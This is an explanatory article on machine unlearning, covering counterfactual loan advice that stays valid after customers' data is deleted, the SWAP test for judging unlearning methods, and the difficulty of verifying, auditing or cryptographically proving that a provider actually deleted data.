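The gradient gᵢ of customer i's error and the average curvature H show how the weights would change without her. β(x) measures how much the borrower's score depends on each weight, and for a linear model it is x. Dividing aᵢ by n, the number of customers, gives the estimated change in the borrower's score.

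This is a rougher estimate than the Newton step because H still includes the deleted person's record. In the earlier example with records 2, 4 and 9, deleting the 9 should move the weight from 5 to 3, but this formula gives 5 − 4/3 ≈ 3.67. With 1,000 records instead of three, the error in an example like this is about 0.1%.

The method treats the combined effect of several deletions as the sum of their individual influences. The most harmful set of k people to delete is then the k with the lowest influences, so the bank only has to sort a list.

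**Require the advice to survive their removal.** The borrower's score under the current model must satisfy

score(x) + (1/n) · (sum of the k lowest influences) ≥ δ

where δ is a safety margin for errors in the estimates. Suppose n = 1,000, k = 2, the two lowest influences are −40 and −25, and δ = 0. Deleting both people would lower the borrower's score by an estimated 65/1,000 = 0.065, so the advice must bring her score to at least 0.065 instead of 0. If every extra 1,000 of income adds 0.05 to her score, she needs to earn about 6,300 more instead of 5,000.

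The influences depend on x, so the bank has to recalculate them as it adjusts the advice. ROCERF adjusts the advice by minimizing the size of the change plus a penalty for missing the required score. It doubles the penalty until the advice meets the requirement, then searches for the smallest penalty that still works.

### What the theorem guarantees

For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, Krishna and colleagues prove that a suitable δ makes the advice valid after every possible deletion of k people, provided such advice exists. Compared with ordinary advice, the extra change it asks of the borrower is at most

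kC / (n‖θ‖)

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the list of weights and C is a constant that does not depend on n. If k stays at 2 while the number of customers doubles, the bound halves. If k is a fixed share of the customers, as in the experiments, the bound does not shrink as the bank grows.

A second theorem covers some nonlinear models, but Krishna and colleagues concede that its assumptions are strong for neural networks. Both theorems assume that the bank retrains its model after deletions. Advice should also still work if the bank uses an unlearning method that comes close enough to retraining, though the margin would have to cover that method's error too.

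A bank that uses the fairness penalty can't apply ROCERF unchanged, because gᵢ includes only a customer's own prediction error. The bank could probably replace gᵢ with the correction Δ from fair unlearning, which also includes comparisons between that customer and the other group, but the guarantee would then need a new proof.

### Does the advice survive in practice?

Krishna and colleagues tested ROCERF on Adult, on the credit records of 1,000 German customers, and on the records of 18,876 defendants, where the model predicts bail decisions. They call this last dataset COMPAS, although it is not the reoffending data that Oesterling and colleagues used. They set k to 0.5% of the training data, deleted a random 0.5% to 5% of that data, retrained, and checked the advice. They repeated this 100 times.

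They compared ROCERF with three other methods. SCFE searches for the smallest change that works on the current model. C-CHVAE searches for advice that resembles real people's records. ROAR searches for advice that still works after small changes in the model's weights, whatever their cause. The table shows the average size of the change each method recommends, measured as the distance between a person's features before and after the change.

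| | SCFE | C-CHVAE | ROAR | ROCERF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, German Credit | 0.82 | 8.51 | 1.45 | 1.35 |
| Logistic regression, COMPAS | 0.78 | 5.93 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression, Adult | 1.04 | 3.79 | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| Neural network, German Credit | 1.18 | 4.45 | 3.84 | 2.76 |
| Neural network, COMPAS | 0.97 | 5.98 | 1.09 | 3.07 |
| Neural network, Adult | 1.00 | 8.83 | 4.07 | 4.06 |

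For logistic regression, ROCERF's advice remained valid 100% of the time in almost every setting, even when far more than k people had their data deleted. SCFE's advice often failed, even when only 0.5% of the data was deleted. The changes ROCERF recommended were larger than SCFE's, by about 10% on Adult, 12% on COMPAS and 65% on German Credit.

The February 2023 preprint tested only random deletions, but the published version adds a greedy search like that of Pawelczyk and colleagues. ROCERF's advice for logistic regression stayed 100% valid on all three datasets when this search chose the deletions and removed at most 0.5% of the data. Krishna and colleagues present this as confirmation of their theorem. The result is encouraging, but the theorem requires a suitable safety margin, δ, which they set to 0 throughout. A greedy search can also miss the worst combination of deletions.

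Results were weaker for neural networks, where ROCERF works from a simple linear approximation of the network around each applicant. On COMPAS, its advice stayed valid after deletions clearly more often than the other methods' advice, but it required changes almost three times as large as ROAR's. On Adult, ROCERF and ROAR were about equal on both measures. The German Credit results mean little because the network rejected only 27 people in the test data, and every method's advice became 100% valid after larger deletions.

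On these datasets, a bank would lose little accuracy by using logistic regression instead of the neural network, and it could much more easily give advice that stays valid after data is deleted. The neural network was 1.7 percentage points more accurate on German Credit and 0.7 points more accurate on Adult, but 0.7 points less accurate on COMPAS.

ROCERF protects the borrower only against deletions. A bank that refits its model every quarter also adds new customers, who may change the weights more than a few deletions do. The bank could cover both cases by promising in writing to approve her if she earns 5,000 more within a year, whatever a later model predicts. It would then bear the risk that a later model is right to reject her.

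## How can anyone tell whether the data has gone?

Oesterling and colleagues relied on a proof, not a test, to show that fair unlearning removes the data's influence. They say earlier work on certified methods commonly did the same. But a proof gives no guarantee if its assumptions are false or the code has a bug, and many unlearning methods for neural networks have no proof. Developers therefore also need a test they can run on the finished model.

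The usual test is a membership inference attack, a program that guesses from a model's behaviour whether an example was in the model's training data. Models are often more confident about their training examples than about new ones, and attacks exploit this difference. After deleting some customers' data, the bank could run an attack on the updated model. If the attack still identifies those customers as training examples, the model still contains information about them.

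### Why an attack's accuracy misleads

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) argue in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* that the attack's raw accuracy is a poor measure of forgetting. The final version appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*. The scores below are from the preprint.

Their main objection is that retraining, which removes the data completely, may not get the best score. Suppose the attack flags anyone the model is confident about, and the customers whose data was deleted happen to have steady incomes and clean payment records. A retrained model would be confident about them too, even without having been trained on their data, so the attack would flag them and appear to have succeeded. An unlearning method that made the model artificially unsure about these customers would score better than retraining.

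The result also depends on which attack the developer runs and whose data is in the forget set (the examples to be deleted). If two research groups use different attacks, their accuracy figures are not comparable.

### The unlearning game

Tu and colleagues borrow a solution from cryptography, where researchers judge a system by how well an attacker can tell two situations apart. Their game has three stages:

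1. The developer randomly splits the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set. The forget and test sets are the same size.
2. The challenger, which is the algorithm under evaluation, trains a model on the retain and forget sets together and then unlearns the forget set.
3. The attacker receives the updated model and some examples, which come either all from the forget set or all from the test set, and guesses which.

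The attacker's advantage is

Adv = | average over all splits of ( Pr[guess "forget" given forget-set examples] − Pr[guess "forget" given test-set examples] ) |

An attacker who guesses "forget" 70% of the time for forgotten examples and 40% of the time for unseen ones has an advantage of 0.3. Tossing a coin gives an advantage of 0, and so does always making the same guess. The score of an unlearning method U is its Unlearning Quality:

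Q(U) = 1 − the largest advantage of any efficient attacker

Retraining scores exactly 1. Swapping the forget and test sets in any split leaves the retain set unchanged. A retrained model depends only on the retain set, so retraining gives the same model (or, where training involves chance, the same probabilities) before and after the swap. The attacker's guesses about a group of people therefore count once with a plus sign, when the group is the forget set, and once with a minus sign, when it is the test set, so they cancel. This holds for every attacker, including one with unlimited computing power.

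### The SWAP test

Averaging over all splits is impractical. With only 22 records, two in the forget set and two in the test set, there are 43,890 splits, and each needs its own training run. The SWAP test uses only two splits, a random one and the same one with its forget and test sets exchanged.

Suppose the bank picks two groups of customers, X and Y, and its attack flags 60% of X and 40% of Y on a retrained model because X contains more clear-cut cases. This gives the attack a bias of 0.2. Now suppose an imperfect unlearning method leaks a little information, so the attack flags a further 10% of whichever group the model was meant to forget.

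| | X is the forget set | Y is the forget set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0 |
| Leaky unlearning | 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3 | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 | 0.1 |

The bias cancels and the leak remains, so retraining scores 1 and the leaky method scores 0.9. The bank can get this result with only two runs of the method it wants to test, without a retrained model.

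A SWAP test moves every example in the forget set to the test set, so none stays in the forget set across both splits. Two independent random splits would overlap. If the forget set is a tenth of the training data, about one in eleven of its members will also be in the other split's forget set, and the test sets overlap in the same way. An attacker with a list of these repeat members could keep drawing examples until one appeared on the list, then answer correctly without looking at the model. Its advantage would be 1 even against retraining, which would then score 0. Real attackers have no such list, but Tu and colleagues worry that attacks based on machine learning could come to behave this way if developers evaluated them on only a few splits.

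A simpler remedy would be to subtract the attack's accuracy on a retrained model from its accuracy on the unlearned one. Tu and colleagues use six invented data points to show that this can fail on a single split. One method leaks twice as much as another, but for one choice of forget set neither leak is large enough to change any of the attack's guesses, so both methods look as good as retraining. The SWAP test gives them scores of 5/6 and 2/3.

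### Scores for image classifiers

Tu and colleagues tested seven unlearning methods, and a model with no unlearning, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The models were ResNets, a common type of neural network for images, and the forget set was a tenth of the training data. They ran several existing attacks, one based on imitation models and others based on whether the model's answer is correct and how confident it is.

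They also trained some models with differential privacy, where a smaller ε means stronger protection for each record. The table compares Unlearning Quality with two alternative scores.

| | Quality, no differential privacy | Quality, ε = 50 | AUC score, no differential privacy | IC score, no differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.488 | 0.975 |
| SSD | 0.888 | 0.996 | 0.244 | 0.174 |
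| Fisher forgetting | 0.709 | 0.973 | 0.325 | 0.344 |
| SalUn | 0.689 | 0.979 | 0.268 | 0.081 |
| Negative gradient | 0.628 | 0.980 | 0.299 | 0.180 |
| No unlearning | 0.587 | 0.972 | 0.380 | 0.005 |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.576 | 0.972 | 0.248 | 0.033 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.574 | 0.973 | 0.247 | 0.346 |

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for other data. Fisher forgetting adds noise to selected weights. Without differential privacy, SSD closed about three quarters of the gap between no unlearning and retraining, and Fisher forgetting closed about 30%. The two methods that change only the last layer did no better than leaving the model unchanged.

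The AUC score is 1 minus the probability that an attack ranks a random forgotten example above a random unseen one, so an attack that guesses at random gives 0.5. At ε = 50, four approximate methods scored slightly above retraining, the fault Tu and colleagues had predicted.

In the interclass confusion (IC) test, the developer swaps the labels of some examples from two categories, such as cats and dogs, then trains the model on them and unlearns them. The score falls if the model still confuses the two categories. At ε = 150, SSD scored 1.000 and retraining 0.972, so this score doesn't reliably rank retraining first either. But it separates no unlearning (0.005) from retraining (0.975) far more clearly than Unlearning Quality does. A developer who mainly wants to catch a method that does nothing might prefer the IC score, although mislabelled photographs are an artificial kind of personal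 data.

Tu and colleagues also fault both rival measures for ranking methods inconsistently as ε changes. Their own score ranks methods more consistently, but its rankings still change. The negative gradient method, which reverses training on the forget set, came second among the approximate methods at every ε they tried and fourth without differential privacy. SSD usually came first, but it came third when the forget set was 40% of the training data. Absolute scores vary even more. Fisher forgetting scored 0.79 in one series of runs and 0.90 in another with the same dataset, network type and share of deletions. A bank could use the test to choose between methods, but it should not set a pass mark such as 0.9.

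### Why a high score can be too generous

The definition of Unlearning Quality assumes the best possible attacker, but experiments can only use the attacks available, so the measured score is an upper limit on the true one, apart from sampling error. The model with no unlearning still scored 0.587, which Tu and colleagues attribute partly to weak attacks.

The AUC results suggest that SSD's score is also too high. Its AUC score of 0.244 means that the attack ranked forgotten examples above unseen ones 75.6% of the time. A standard geometric argument shows that, at some cut-off, the attack must flag forgotten examples at least 30 percentage points more often than unseen ones. Yet SSD's quality of 0.888 implies an advantage of only about 11 points. Bias could explain the difference, but that ranking figure was close to 50% for retraining, so there was probably little bias to cancel. The attacks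 may have used cut-offs that suited the original model better than the updated one. Tu and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

All the attacks in the experiments also use one example at a time, while the game allows an attacker to draw many from the same set. Suppose an attack flags 55% of forgotten examples and 50% of unseen ones. With one example, its advantage is 0.05, which gives a quality of 0.95. An attacker who knows both rates can draw 1,000 examples and check whether more than 52.5% are flagged, which raises the advantage to about 0.89. Tu and colleagues think combining examples this way is realistic, because a developer who collects images from the web will probably take all or none of those on a given page.

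Averages can also hide people who are badly exposed. If an attack identifies 10 of 1,000 forgotten customers with certainty and reveals nothing about the rest, its advantage is 0.01 and the method scores 0.99. The game can give sensitive records more weight, but the experiments weighted all records equally. The theorems also require random splits, so they don't cover deletions that come mainly from one group.

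### What the theorem adds

Tu and colleagues prove that any method with certified removal, meaning a proven limit on how far its models differ from retrained ones, has

Q ≥ (4 − 4δ) / (e^ε + 1) − 1

For ε = 0.44 and δ = 0.0001, the guaranteed quality is 0.57. The guarantee reaches zero at ε ≈ 1.1 and is uninformative above that, because no score can be negative. The neural network experiments used ε = 50, 150 and 600. Differential privacy at ε = 50 also protects only one record at a time, so for a forget set of well over a thousand images the corresponding ε would exceed 50,000. Scores fell as ε rose, as expected, but this doesn't test the theorem.

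The proof is also looser than it needs to be, because it compares each unlearned model with a retrained one. Comparing the two models of a swapped pair directly gives Q ≥ 2/(e^(2ε) + 1) when δ is zero. This bound, which is not in the paper, never reaches zero, but at ε = 3 it guarantees only that Q is at least 0.005.

In a smaller experiment, Tu and colleagues used values of ε small enough for the theorem to give a useful bound. They applied the certified method of Guo and colleagues to a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 8s. The measured advantage fell from 0.010 at ε = 0.8 to 0.003 at ε = 0.3, compared with 0.002 for retraining. The theorem's upper bounds at those settings are 0.76 and 0.30. Fair unlearning extends this method, so the result is the nearest available evidence that fair unlearning removes data's influence in practice. Running the SWAP test on fair unlearning itself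 would take modest work, since its models are quick to retrain.

### Rating a method and checking a deletion

A SWAP test evaluates an unlearning algorithm but relies on the developer's honesty, because the developer chooses the records, trains the models, runs the attacks and reports the score. The former customer who asked the bank to erase her data learns nothing about her own record from that score, and she can't tell whether the bank ran the tested algorithm when her request arrived.

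Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, distinguish evaluation of this kind from verification, which has to work even if the provider cheats. A provider might cheat because unlearning takes computation and can make the model less accurate. They discuss two kinds of verification. In the first, people plant altered records before training, request their deletion, and check whether the model still reacts to them. This doesn't help a customer who gave the bank her true details. In the second, the provider logs every step of retraining, including the data used, and a checker repeats the steps.

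Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that a dishonest provider could pass both checks and still preserve information from the deleted data. Different records can change a model's weights in nearly the same way, so a provider can select from the remaining data to produce a model much like the old one, with a training log that omits the deleted record. The team concentrated on retraining from scratch, so their result means that a provider can fake even the method that researchers treat as the standard. A checker would need to control how the provider selects data at each step, as well as confirm that the steps took place.

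Later work has not settled on one approach. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) calls verification methods fragmented and finds no common framework for judging them.

### Audits

Some researchers test whether an attacker can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one, rather than forgotten examples from unseen ones. According to *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025), an attacker can do so for representative unlearning methods. Methods based on differential privacy can pass this test, but only if the model loses most of its usefulness. The test is stricter than the SWAP test and less closely tied to harm. An unlearned model might differ from a retrained one only in being slightly less accurate, which would reveal that unlearning had taken place but not whose data was involved.

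Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test a claimed ε directly. They divide some of the data into batches and choose half at random. The algorithm trains on the chosen batches and the retained data, then unlearns those batches. The auditor guesses from the final model which batches were chosen. If ε were small, the auditor could seldom do much better than chance, so a high rate of correct guesses over several runs shows, with 95% confidence, that ε is at least a certain size.

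On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 categories, two methods whose proofs cover neural networks passed. Fine-tuning on the retained data had an ε of at least 81.5 when the forget set was random. The highest lower bound on ε was 142.5, a level at which the guarantee is worthless. It was for a method that takes a Newton-style step and has a proof only for convex objectives. Fair unlearning also has a proof only for convex objectives, so it could fail in the same way on a neural network.

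The audit can show that a claim of unlearning is false, but not that it is true. For one method, which reverses training on the forget set, the minimum ε was only 0.17 on Shakespeare's plays but 79.5 on the photographs. Even for a simple convex problem with a certified ε of 10, the best minimum was about 2.5. The main theorem also covers only δ = 0. The auditor has to rerun training and unlearning, about 60 times for the uncertified methods. A regulator could do this with the bank's credit model, but hardly with a very large one.

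In *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly report that methods based on the Hessian or the related Fisher matrix failed their audit, even when the methods came with certificates. They also designed the audit to resist providers who only pretend to unlearn.

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) compares 12 measures of forgetting in language models, using more than 450 models for which the researchers already know whether the information is present. This shows directly how often a measure is wrong and whether small changes to a model can make it wrong. Tu and colleagues had no known answers to check against and judged their score mainly by its theoretical properties and its trend with ε.

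### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can replace some of the trust that audits require. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe one type of scheme in which the provider publishes a short mathematical proof that it carried out the agreed unlearning steps correctly. The proof can also show that the deleted record is missing from the new training data. A customer could check the proof without seeing anyone else's records or repeating the computation.

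Such a proof establishes only that the bank carried out the agreed procedure. It would be valid even if that procedure leaked information about the customer's data. She also needs assurance that the model in the proof is the one that now scores applicants. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume that a checker can confirm this match, because without it a log of retraining would not be evidence about the model in use.

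Balbás, Fiore and colleagues (2026), in *FHorgEt*, protect the data during training as well. They combine homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, with secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Their trial implementation needed only a little more computation than encrypted training alone, but encrypted training already takes far more computation than training on ordinary data. The method might be practical for a credit model with thirty features, but much less so for a large neural network.

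A bank gains less from encrypting the training if it already holds its customers' records in readable form. The former customer would still have to trust that the bank hadn't kept another copy of her file or of the old model.
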